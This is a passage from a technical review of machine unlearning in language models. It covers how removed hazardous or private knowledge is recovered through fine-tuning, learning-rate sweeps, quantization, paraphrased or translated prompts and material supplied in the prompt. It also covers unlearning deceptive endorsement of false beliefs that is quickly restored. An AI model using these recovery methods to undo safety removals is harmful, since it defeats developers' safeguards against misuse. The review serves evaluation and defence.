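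Their explanation is that unlearning usually changes a model's internal activity along the few directions in which it varies most, and that training easily reverses those changes. The new method concentrates on the other directions. Part of the gain came from the earlier techniques it was combined with, which reached 37.2% without it. Rosati and colleagues did not include the new method in their sweep, so its budget at other learning rates is less certain.

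Held-out facts are less useful when the target is a skill. Practising on some espresso machine faults would help a model diagnose others even if it had never had the skill, so improvement on the held-out faults would not be evidence that the skill had survived removal. Deeb and Roger excluded skill-based questions from their version of WMDP for a similar reason.

A second design works better for skills. Testers give the unlearned model and a reference model the same further training and compare their progress, as in the espresso example and Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. But any doubt about whether the reference model is the right one also applies to the comparison.

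### Filtering before training

Filtered models are also candidates for release, and they have produced some of the largest recovery budgets so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text about dual-use biology. The strict filter discarded documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from relevant papers, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

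The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this training throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. As a control, they also fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. This did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on harmful text.

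A model can do well on the biology part of WMDP without knowing much biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore also used modified versions of the test. For one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. For another, they hid the options from the model and compared the probability it gave to each answer separately.

The learning-rate sweep gave a much less favourable result for one of these filtered models. At the highest rate, the model passed 60% in about 126 steps, but at a third of that rate it was at 47.6% after 510 steps. O'Brien and colleagues had used a rate between the two. The sweep also appears to have used the full set of questions, including the guessable ones, so its training budget is not directly comparable with theirs.

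The choice of unit can also change how large a budget looks. O'Brien and colleagues ran their 10,000 steps in about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour each. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Anyone who states a budget should therefore say whether they assume the attacker already has the data.

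A removal claim should also say whether the attacker may give the model documents to read. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models, which had not learned the material in training, did well when they could see the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with access to the abstract.

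Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. This preserves more useful text, since a document about farming may contain only two sentences on disease. Their classifier marks the tokens to filter. In one version, the model can read the marked tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, called token removal, a placeholder replaces the marked tokens, so the model neither reads them nor learns to predict them. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

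The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered model. For each model, they used the learning rate at which it caught up fastest, which avoids much of the problem with testing a single rate. The table shows how much text each model with 1.8 billion weights needed, as a multiple of the amount the RMU model needed.

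| Method | Medical text needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 |
| Marked tokens readable but not learned | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

The model treated with RMU recovered first, even though it had started out much worse at predicting medical text. A low score immediately after removal was therefore a poor predictor of how long the removal would last.

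The gap between RMU and filtering widened with model size. Larger models of every kind needed less fine-tuning relative to their pre-training compute, but this ratio fell faster for RMU than for the filtered models. If the trend continues, relearning tests on small models will understate the advantage of filtering. However, the largest model tested was small, and the advantage of whole-document filtering was modest. The size of the benefit evidently depends on how the filter works and on what counts as full recovery.

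### Removal designed to survive retraining

Filtering is of little use to a developer who discovers the problem after training. The developer can instead simulate relearning during unlearning, as TAR does, and adjust the weights until the removal survives. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried this with a behaviour instead of a body of knowledge. They used two 32-billion-weight models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. When instructed to please the user, both models often endorsed a false belief that they would correct when asked neutrally.

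The first version of their unlearning trained the models to answer as they would without the pressure. On the questions used for the relearning test, false endorsements fell from 71.1% to 1.1% in QwQ and from 63.1% to 4.9% in the DeepSeek model. Ten training steps on deceptive examples raised the rates to 65.2% and 82.5%, respectively. The researchers' preferred method, which preserves more of the models' ordinary behaviour, was about as easy to reverse.

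To check whether ten examples could simply have taught the behaviour, they gave the same examples to the original models. These then endorsed false beliefs on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had previously resisted, so the unlearned models had apparently kept something that made the behaviour easier to restore. A hundred steps of harmless training on the models' own honest answers left the removal almost intact, unlike the harmless training that Łucki and colleagues tested with hazardous knowledge.

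In the hardened version, each unlearning step simulated 16 steps of an attack and trained the model to remain honest afterwards. After ten deceptive examples, the rates were only 4.0% and 10.7%. But on QwQ the protection had failed by twenty-five examples, and tripling the learning rate brought the rates back to 72.9% and 49.5%. Hardening also made the models worse at following harmless instructions. QwQ's compliance with one set of these was 70.6%, compared with 94.2% before unlearning and 74.8% after unlearning without hardening.

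A developer could say that the hardened model resists fine-tuning on ten examples at one learning rate, but it would be false to say that it resists fine-tuning in general.

Rosati and colleagues instead made the weights difficult to train at all. Their method, SpecDef, greatly enlarges certain quantities in a few layers and adds other layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. Ordinary training then becomes unstable and breaks the model before it can relearn anything. With a strong enough setting, the model broke down in this way at every learning rate they tried on Llama 3.1 8B.

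SpecDef leaves the model's answers essentially unchanged, so it removes no knowledge by itself, but it could still give a model a very high recovery budget in a test that used only ordinary training. The researchers also prove that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can undo it, using resources that grow in proportion to the increase in the model's size. They see such methods as a safeguard against accidental misuse, with limited security against a determined attacker. A relearning test measures how hard it is to restore a capability, but it can't establish on its own why restoring it was hard.

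### When the developer keeps the weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, so the company keeps control of the finished model and can alter it before anyone uses it. McKinney and colleagues studied this arrangement with RMU, ELM and their own method, K-FADE. None of the three withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. After training on related documents, the models regained nearly all of their performance on WMDP's biology questions.

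But the developer can store the change that unlearning made to the weights and apply it again:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights).

The repair is a single addition for each weight, so it takes very little compute. It lowered the biology scores again, even for models fine-tuned directly on part of the forget set, and it worked best with K-FADE. It recovers some of the unlearning effect but may not recover all of it, so the developer would need to test each repaired model. The same technique can help a developer update its own model without repeating the whole unlearning process.

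The repair offers no protection for an open-weight model, because someone who has deliberately restored a capability will not apply it. The same unlearned model can therefore have a small recovery budget for someone with the weights and a much larger one for a customer of a fine-tuning service. Anyone who makes a relearning claim should state which of these people it covers.

### Can a finite test prove a minimum cost?

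A developer wants to say that recovering the capability takes at least a certain amount of resources. Tests can't establish that minimum, because a successful recovery shows only that the resources it used were enough. However many attempts fail, there may be an untried method that needs fewer. O'Brien and colleagues accept this about their own work, and say that attacks they didn't use could probably extract more from their models.

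Past results give good reason for this worry. Łucki and colleagues modified an attack that earlier researchers had found ineffective against RMU, and used it to recover much of the knowledge RMU had hidden. TAR looked secure at one learning rate but failed at the next higher one. A finding that a capability stays gone for 10,000 training steps is therefore unlikely to hold for every attack and learning rate.

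The objection defeats any claim that recovery is impossible below a certain level of effort, but not a claim that specified attempts at recovery failed. Safe ratings are claims of the second kind. A 30-minute rating means that a safe resisted specified tools for 30 minutes in a test, though a more skilful burglar might need less time. Buyers still find the rating useful because it rules out the easiest methods and lets them compare safes.

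A relearning test can do the same if the developer runs the attempts at several learning rates, includes harmless training data and publishes the attempts. It would have exposed most of the unlearning methods described here within a hundred steps. It can also show that a customer's routine fine-tuning won't bring the capability back, which matters even if a determined expert could restore it.

The claim should state only what the experiments showed, for example "None of the following attempts restored a score of 60% within 10,000 steps." Others can check that statement, and the developer should withdraw or revise it when someone finds a way to restore the score in fewer steps. "Restoring this capability takes at least 10,000 steps" goes beyond what any of these experiments could show.

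## Is it enough that the model does not disclose the material?

Most people who use an AI model type questions and read the answers but never train it. A developer mainly concerned about these users may promise only that the answers won't contain the material.

### What the promise covers

Non-disclosure can apply to the model alone or to the whole system, including its filters, search tools and memory of earlier conversations. Either can pass a test that the other fails, because a filter may block material the model would output, and a search tool may retrieve material the model no longer contains.

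Testers must also decide how to combine the results of many questions. Let d(q) be the probability that the answer to question q discloses the material, and let t be the tolerance. An average-case standard requires

average of d(q) over a stated list of questions ≤ t,

while a worst-case standard requires

d(q) ≤ t for every question q of a stated kind.

Suppose the espresso chatbot reveals nothing on 98 of the firm's 100 questions but always answers the other two correctly. Its average disclosure rate is 2%, and its worst-case rate is 100%. The average is a reasonable measure when harm grows with the number of disclosures, as when a chatbot reproduces a newspaper's articles. The worst case matters more for a home address or a dangerous recipe, because a single answer can cause the harm and people will rephrase a question until they get one. Testers can't try every possible wording, so they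 can only search for bad cases.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that includes such a search. The task is to make a model forget 200 famous people, such as Stephen King. GPT-4 wrote questions from their Wikipedia pages, and the researchers kept those that Llama 3 8B could answer. The result was 2,879 ordinary questions, 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, and 6,984 adversarial prompts of nine types, some of which ask the model to play a role. After unlearning, models revealed more in response to the blanks and the adversarial prompts than to the ordinary questions. Reporting only the ordinary questions would therefore have made the removal look better than it was.

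### What the scores record

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 4,157 of them, and its conference version has 3,668. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, Li, Pan and colleagues asked about knowledge that leads up to a hazard, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. They also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a fair proxy.

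The scoring program takes whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so the model cannot refuse to answer. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They don't regard a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

RWKU measures text overlap with a score called ROUGE-L, as do the news and Harry Potter tests in MUSE. The score is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and a reference answer. RWKU's version divides the length of that series by the length of the reference answer.

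Suppose the reference is "tighten the bolt to nine newton metres", which has seven words. The answer "the bolt needs nine newton metres" is correct and shares five of them in order, so it scores 71%. "Tighten the bolt to six newton metres" is wrong but shares six, so it scores 86%. The refusal "I cannot help with that" shares none, so it scores zero.

Testers may also record the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, or the share of questions it declines. The table compares the expected results for a model that refuses every question about the material with those for a model never trained on it.

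| Measure | Model that always refuses | Model never trained on the material |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four-option questions | Depends on what remains in the weights | About 25%, or more if the options contain hints |
| Text overlap with a reference answer | Near zero | Above zero, from guesses and other sources |
| Probability of the correct answer | Usually very low | Low for obscure facts, high for common knowledge |
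| Refusal rate | 100% | Often low, because it may guess |

A lower score is therefore not always better. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a score far below 25% would be evidence that the model retains the information, since random guessing would rarely score so low.

MUSE's Harry Potter results show the same pattern as its news results. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model retrained without the novels scored 28.9 for overlap on questions about them, presumably in part because its training data still included pages from a fan wiki. Two unlearning methods scored zero on these questions, but also on questions about material the model was supposed to keep.

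Some researchers want the model to refuse. *Replay What Matters* (2026) describes a measure, forget naturalness, that rewards fluent refusals that don't reveal the target. Such refusals are a sensible aim for a product, but a model that does well on this measure may be easy to tell apart from one that guesses because it was never trained on the material.

### How developers suppress answers

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes the model's internal activity, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Before training starts, the developer picks a random direction u and a strength c. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

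‖h_new(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h_new(harmless text) − h_old(harmless text)‖².

Here h_old and h_new are the activity at one chosen layer before and after the change, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activity on hazardous text towards an arbitrary pattern that later layers can't use. The second keeps the activity on harmless text close to what it was.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Its score on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Closely related subjects suffered more, and the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. In a small test on another model, an automated attack got the original version to answer a hazardous question in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned version was still producing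 gibberish at 2,500 steps.

These results are good evidence that the model does not disclose the material under the conditions tested, but they don't show that it resembles a model that never learned the subject. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, as the last section noted, so a model that knows no biology can still score well above 31%. Yoon and colleagues classify such methods as obfuscation because the methods make the model unreliable on the target instead of making it behave like a retrained model.

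Negative preference optimization, or NPO, works on the probability of particular answers. It borrows from a common training method that shows a model pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but uses only rejected ones, taken from the forget set. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. In the formula that Ren and colleagues reproduce, the loss for one answer is equivalent to

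(2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive setting. Training lowers r, and the push weakens as r falls. With β = 1, once the answer is a hundredth as probable as it was, the push is about 2% of its initial strength. Gradient ascent has no such brake, which is one reason it wrecks models so quickly. NPO slows the damage but doesn't always prevent it, and it was one of the two methods that scored zero on everything in the Harry Potter test.

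Refusal training only teaches the model to decline. Yoon and colleagues describe a variant that instead steers the model's internal activity towards the patterns it has when it can't answer a question. Both methods change when the model answers and may leave the underlying knowledge in place.

Other methods leave the weights unchanged. Besides output filters, developers use input filters, which stop certain questions before they reach the model, and system prompts, which give the model standing instructions that users don't see. Ren and colleagues also describe systems that keep the forget set in a searchable database. When a question matches an entry, the system adds an instruction to keep that information confidential. The developer may be able to say truthfully that the chatbot doesn't disclose the manual, even though the system contains a complete copy of it.

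### Rephrasing, translation and compression

Many of these methods can fail when a question changes slightly. Yoon and colleagues review studies in which testers often recovered content that had supposedly been removed by paraphrasing questions, combining them with others or asking them in another language. A test in English with one fixed wording is therefore weak support for a claim about a chatbot that people use in dozens of languages.

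Answers can also return when nobody is trying to recover them. Companies often make a model cheaper to run through quantization, which compresses it by storing each weight with fewer bits. Zhang and colleagues tested unlearned models before and after quantization. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, the models at first retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After quantization to four bits, they retained 83%.

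The table gives some of their results for the Harry Potter novels. The scores measure how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text.

| Model | Before compression | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with the same penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |
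| NPO, with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 |

Before compression, the model unlearned with the table's version of gradient ascent scored almost the same as the retrained model. Compression then brought back most of the text in the unlearned model but had little effect on the retrained one. The text must therefore still have been in the unlearned model's weights before compression.

The explanation is rounding. Compression to N bits replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

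compressed weight = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight)/2^(N−1).

Zhang and colleagues use an example in which the largest weight is 200, so rounded values are 25 apart with four bits and about 1.6 apart with eight. If unlearning moves one weight from 3 to 7, both values round to zero with four bits, and the change disappears. With eight bits, they become about 3.1 and 6.3, so most of the change survives. This fits the finding that 8-bit compression made little difference. Coarse rounding erases small changes, and unlearning methods keep their changes to the weights small to protect the model's other abilities.

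Larger changes to the model last longer but can do more harm. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate, updating only the parts of the network most involved in the target. With one form of gradient ascent, the overlap score stayed at zero after compression, but the model's truthfulness score had already fallen from 35.1 to 0.2 before compression.

Newer unlearning methods hold up better under compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at eight or four bits, including on WMDP, although 4-bit compression reduced the model's general ability somewhat. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept the overlap with news articles at 5.8 after 4-bit compression. The model's score on questions about the articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 33.1 that MUSE reports for a retrained model. A developer should still test the compressed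 version if that is the one customers will use.

### Bringing the material back from outside

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even perfect removal from the weights can't guarantee that a model won't disclose the material, because a user can put the missing knowledge in the prompt. Language models can learn from text in a conversation without any change to their weights.

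In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still knows what cats, stripes and size are, because it needs those concepts for other animals. A user can therefore describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the concept of stripes as well, and the model would no longer understand zebras.

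Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters that detect attempts to reintroduce the knowledge. They apply the argument to content that a model should not produce for anyone, and exclude deletion for privacy. They report no experiments, but the filtered biology models in the last section behaved as they predict when given the relevant abstract.

Users can supply removed material in their prompts, but how much this matters depends on what they have to supply. If a bolt's torque has been removed from a chatbot, the user would have to type in the torque to get it back, so the chatbot would disclose nothing new. But a user who pastes in one page of the manual may get expert help with a repair, because the chatbot can combine that page with its general knowledge. The possibility of users supplying the material is a strong objection to a promise that the model can't perform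 a task, but a much weaker objection to a promise that it won't reveal a particular fact.

Personal information can fall between these cases. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records but with those of many similar people. A user who supplies the person's address and a few other public facts may get an accurate guess about the person's health, which is private.

A deployed chatbot may obtain the missing material without the user supplying it. Suppose a dealer has uploaded the espresso manual to a shared workspace that the chatbot can search. The chatbot may also have saved a summary of an earlier conversation about the manual, which could remain after the original file is deleted. A web search might also find a leaked copy. Xu and colleagues also list search indexes, caches and the records of connected tools among the places where information can survive.

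The proposed rule for passing is strict. The remaining influence must be below its threshold on every declared route, under every tested form of access and at every time tested, and the system must still be useful. Averaging across routes would hide a failure on one of them. A chatbot that reveals nothing from its weights but repeats a manual stored in its workspace has still disclosed the material. If the developer knows of a route but can't inspect it, such as a partner's database, that part of the claim remains untested.

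### When controlling the output is enough

This evidence counts against treating non-disclosure as proof that the material has left the weights. It matters less when the harm comes from users reading the model's answers and the provider never releases the weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, while deletion laws may require removal.

In such cases, removing training data may not solve the problem. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a certain phone number could still produce it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. A filter that blocks the number would protect its owner better. Suppression can also cover ideas that the developer can't trace to particular documents, and it usually costs far less than retraining.

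A provider can change a filter quickly when someone finds a way around it, whereas another round of unlearning takes longer and may damage the model. An output filter also checks the final answer, so it can catch material that came from a search tool or the user's prompt. A provider can also set different rules for different users. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users an unlearned model while approved virologists and security researchers use the original under strict conditions, which is possible only if the provider keeps a copy that still contains the material.

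Filters make mistakes in both directions, and a user may be able to split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless. Shumailov and colleagues add that a malicious user may learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing. A provider that sees the traffic can respond to some of these problems, but it has to keep doing so. Any change to the model, the filters or the sources the system can search may reopen a route that was closed in an earlier test, so a provider that wants to keep making the claim has to repeat the tests.

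## Does meeting one standard mean meeting another?

In the espresso example, the unlearned chatbot met the non-disclosure standard but failed the relearning standard. If meeting one standard in some other pair always meant meeting the other, a developer could test for the first and claim both. Only one pair comes close to this, since a model whose weights have the same probability distribution as the reference model's will relearn the material no faster than the reference model does.

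The table shows what meeting each standard guarantees about meeting the others. The never-trained standard has two rows because testers can compare either weights or only behaviour, meaning the answers to a chosen set of prompts.

| If a model meets this standard | Never-trained (weights) | Relearning | Non-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained, judged by weights | – | It relearns no faster than the reference model, which may be very fast | Not guaranteed |
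| Never-trained, judged by behaviour | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Relearning | Not guaranteed, and sometimes impossible | – | Only that the score starts below the recovery threshold |
| Non-disclosure | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | – |

### What equal weights guarantee

Exact unlearning has the same probability as retraining of producing any given set of weights. Let U stand for the unlearned weights, R for the reference model's weights, and T for anything someone later does to a model's weights, such as training them on the manual for 200 steps. Then

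if U and R have the same distribution, T(U) and T(R) have the same distribution.

This holds because T starts from a set of weights, and every possible set has the same probability under both procedures, so every possible result does too. If 3% of reference models would regain the old quiz score within 200 steps, 3% of unlearned models would as well. T can include any training text, learning rate or trick, even one that nobody has invented yet, so the proof covers more than any list of failed attempts could.

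Approximate unlearning gives a looser limit, because the (ε, δ) inequality also applies to the chance that a model recovers the capability within a given number of steps. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an unlearned model is at most about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to recover it within that many steps.

Few developers can use the exact guarantee. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the only known way to unlearn exactly in models such as neural networks is to retrain all or part of the model. The guarantee also applies only to what people can do with the new weights alone. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025) reports that someone who also has the old model can use both to extract removed data, even after full retraining.

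*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) proves that SISA's difficulty with deletion requests made in response to a published model disappears if training is deterministic and unlearning is exact. Every published model is then the one that retraining on the remaining data would have produced, whatever people ask to delete next.

### Why there is no minimum cost

The guarantee compares the unlearned model with the reference model, and the reference model may itself learn the material almost at once. The simplest case is a model with a single weight, w. Its input x is always +1 or −1, its output is w × x, and the right answer is x, so the target weight is 1. The model has seen no examples, its weight is 0, and it answers 0 to everything. Training reduces half the squared error, which is

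½(wx − x)² = ½(w − 1)²,

because x² is always 1. At w = 0 the slope of this curve is −1. A training step subtracts the learning rate times the slope, so with a learning rate of 1,

new w = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a complete absence of information about the material cannot guarantee slow relearning. In their example, a model with no such information becomes perfect after one training step. At a learning rate of 0.1, however, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the same model needs 22 steps to reduce its loss by 99%.

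They built a larger example by adding a few layers to Pythia-160M, a small language model, to sort news articles into four topics. They set these layers to output zero for every article, so the output contained no information about the topic. In the typical run, the model sorted at least 70% of the articles correctly after a single training step. Pythia-160M already represented the articles in a way that distinguished the topics, so training only had to connect that representation to the answers.

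A model never trained on a task can even learn it faster than an unlearned model relearns it. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news into four topics, then made it unlearn two of them. The unlearned model needed an average of 252 steps to recover those two topics, while a copy that had never had the news training needed 75. The comparison is uneven, because the copy without news training scored only 34.1% on the other two topics, against 96.3% for the unlearned model, and BERT's original training data may have included news. Still, general language training evidently made the task quick to learn, since a network with random weights needed more than 1,000 steps.

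The same could happen with the espresso manual. A chatbot that knows every other manufacturer's machines may need very little training to learn one more. Full retraining would give the firm a model without the manual's influence, but the developer would have to test that model before promising that relearning takes 1,000 steps.

### Matching behaviour is weaker than matching weights

Developers usually compare answers because they can't compare distributions of weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that answers like the reference model also relearns like it. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's predictions in both languages, a method called distillation, until their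 predictions nearly matched. They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same predictions.

Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and recorded the best result across those rates at each point in training. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the reference model and the fresh network, which learned it at about the same speed. The same thing happened with 300-million-weight models that were supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

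Both copies gave almost the same answers as the reference model, so the difference probably came from what the bilingual model's weights still held. This is strong evidence against inferring a recovery budget from behaviour, although both experiments used small models and artificial targets. Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training text, far more than any hazardous subject would.

The result for the fresh network suggests a remedy: unlearn first, then distil the result into a blank network. To save compute, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from partly damaged weights:

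starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise.

Here β sets the size of the noise. A larger α damages the model more, which makes the distillation take longer and the removal harder to undo. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60–80% of the compute. It did less well on WMDP's hazardous knowledge, where it lowered a two-billion-weight model's general knowledge score by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off there. The researchers think their method did less well on WMDP because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as was used in pre-training.

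The bilingual model's answers only nearly matched the reference model's, so small remaining differences may have helped it relearn. Such differences aren't necessary, though, as a model with two weights shows. Let its output be a × b × x, with the same right answer as before. The output is always zero if a = 0 and b = 1, and also if both weights are 0, so no question could distinguish the two versions. With a learning rate of 1, the first version learns the task in one step, but the second never learns it by ordinary training, because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight and both are zero.

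A large network can compute exactly the same answers with many different sets of weights. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of one unlearned BERT-Tiny model without changing any of its answers, and the number of steps needto recover the removed capability fell from 280 to 25. This was a single run, but it is enough to show that models with identical behaviour can differ greatly in how many steps recovery takes.

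### Did filtering make Deep Ignorance harder to retrain?

They then applied the same idea to two models with 6.9 billion weights from the Deep Ignorance experiment, one trained on strictly filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They set aside 100 of WMDP's biology questions for testing and fine-tuned each model on the rest for 293 steps, in three runs that differed only in the order of the questions. The table gives the median number of steps to reach 60% on the training questions and the average final scores.

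| Model | Steps to reach 60% | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model erased its advantage on the training questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model left its answers at release unchanged but made it slower to learn than the filtered one, even though it had already trained on all the biology text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once testers allow for such rewriting.

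That conclusion is too strong for these numbers. On the held-out questions, the faster filtered model still ended six points below the unfiltered one. A recovery budget also depends on the fastest attempt against each model, and the experiment did not include an unfiltered model rewritten to learn faster. If that model improved as much as the filtered one did, the gap would return.

The test was also small. The researchers checked scores every 25 steps, so the gap between 125 and 150 steps is a single interval, and final scores had standard deviations of about two to eight points between runs. They used one learning rate and trained on quiz questions, whereas the original experiment used about 10,000 steps of training on biology text. The evidence shows that a difference in retraining speed between two released models may come partly from how their weights are written, so testers should try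 function-preserving changes before crediting the training data. It doesn't show that filtering is useless against retraining.

### Resisting more than a never-trained model

A developer can also make a model harder to teach than one that has never seen the material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medical knowledge in *DETER*. They removed the documents most strongly related to medicine, which made up 20% of the tokens in the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They therefore suppressed the knowledge throughout pre-training instead of afterwards.

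They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took, averaged over three fine-tuning runs. "Token filtering" refers to Rathi and Radford's token removal. The RMU column is for models that received both filtering and RMU.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
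|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression raised the requirement about twentyfold over document filtering alone. The filtered model is a rough stand-in for one that never saw medical text, since no filter catches everything. But even before fine-tuning, the suppressed model clearly differed from the filtered one, giving much lower probabilities to correct answers on medical tests while its loss on general text barely changed. The suppressed model would therefore do well under a relearning standard but fail the never-trained standard.

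Poor performance at release was again a poor predictor of resistance to fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment, Glarou and Jaggi compared two ways of keeping the running averages that guide each training step. One version raised the loss on medical text by 10.99 and the other by 0.47. But nearly all of the first version's extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, and the two versions needed almost the same number of tokens to catch up.

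Despite the large improvement, restoring the capability took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the number used to pre-train the largest model. Every method in the table failed within the budget tested. The researchers used medicine as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge and pre-trained each model only once. Because they applied RMU to models that had already undergone filtering, the results do not show how suppression compares with RMU on an ordinary model. They chose the fastest learning rate for each model but did not try every possible change to the weights, so the kind of rewriting used on Deep Ignorance might reduce the advantage.

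Two standards also conflict when one requires a model to resist relearning more than the reference model does. In the espresso example, the reference model learned the manual in 2,000 steps. If the firm's contract required at least 5,000, a perfectly retrained model would fail. Any model that passed would differ from the reference model, so it could not also meet the never-trained standard.

A relearning standard can apply to facts that a model has never learned. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop models trained on 180 of TOFU's invented authors from learning about the other 20. The method briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on some of the forbidden facts to find which internal units respond. It then pushes those units in the original model into a range where training hardly changes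 them. An attacker later fine-tunes the model on different facts about the same 20 authors.

The researchers recorded how much of the forbidden answers testers could extract, counting only attacks that left the model at least 90% as useful as before. On Llama 3.2 1B, the defence reduced the highest extraction score from 50.1% to 27.9%, slightly better than the best existing method's 30.5%. On the largest model, Qwen3.5 9B, the score fell only from 98.5% to 98.4%, or to 96.1% when the defender had prepared with the attacker's own data. In that last case the defence delayed learning more clearly, with a score of 45.1% halfway through the attack, compared with 90.9% without the defence.

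These models had never learned the protected facts, so the developer had nothing to remove. A developer could truthfully say that such a model is hard to teach, but that would not be a removal claim.

### What slow relearning leaves open

A model can relearn as slowly as the reference model and still hold the secret in its weights. In the earlier model with one weight, for example, the secret could be whether the target weight is +1 or −1. One training example reveals the secret and, at a learning rate of 0.1, moves the weight from 0 to either +0.1 or −0.1. Fifty harmless examples with a target of 0 then each multiply the weight by 0.9, leaving it at about +0.0005 or −0.0005.

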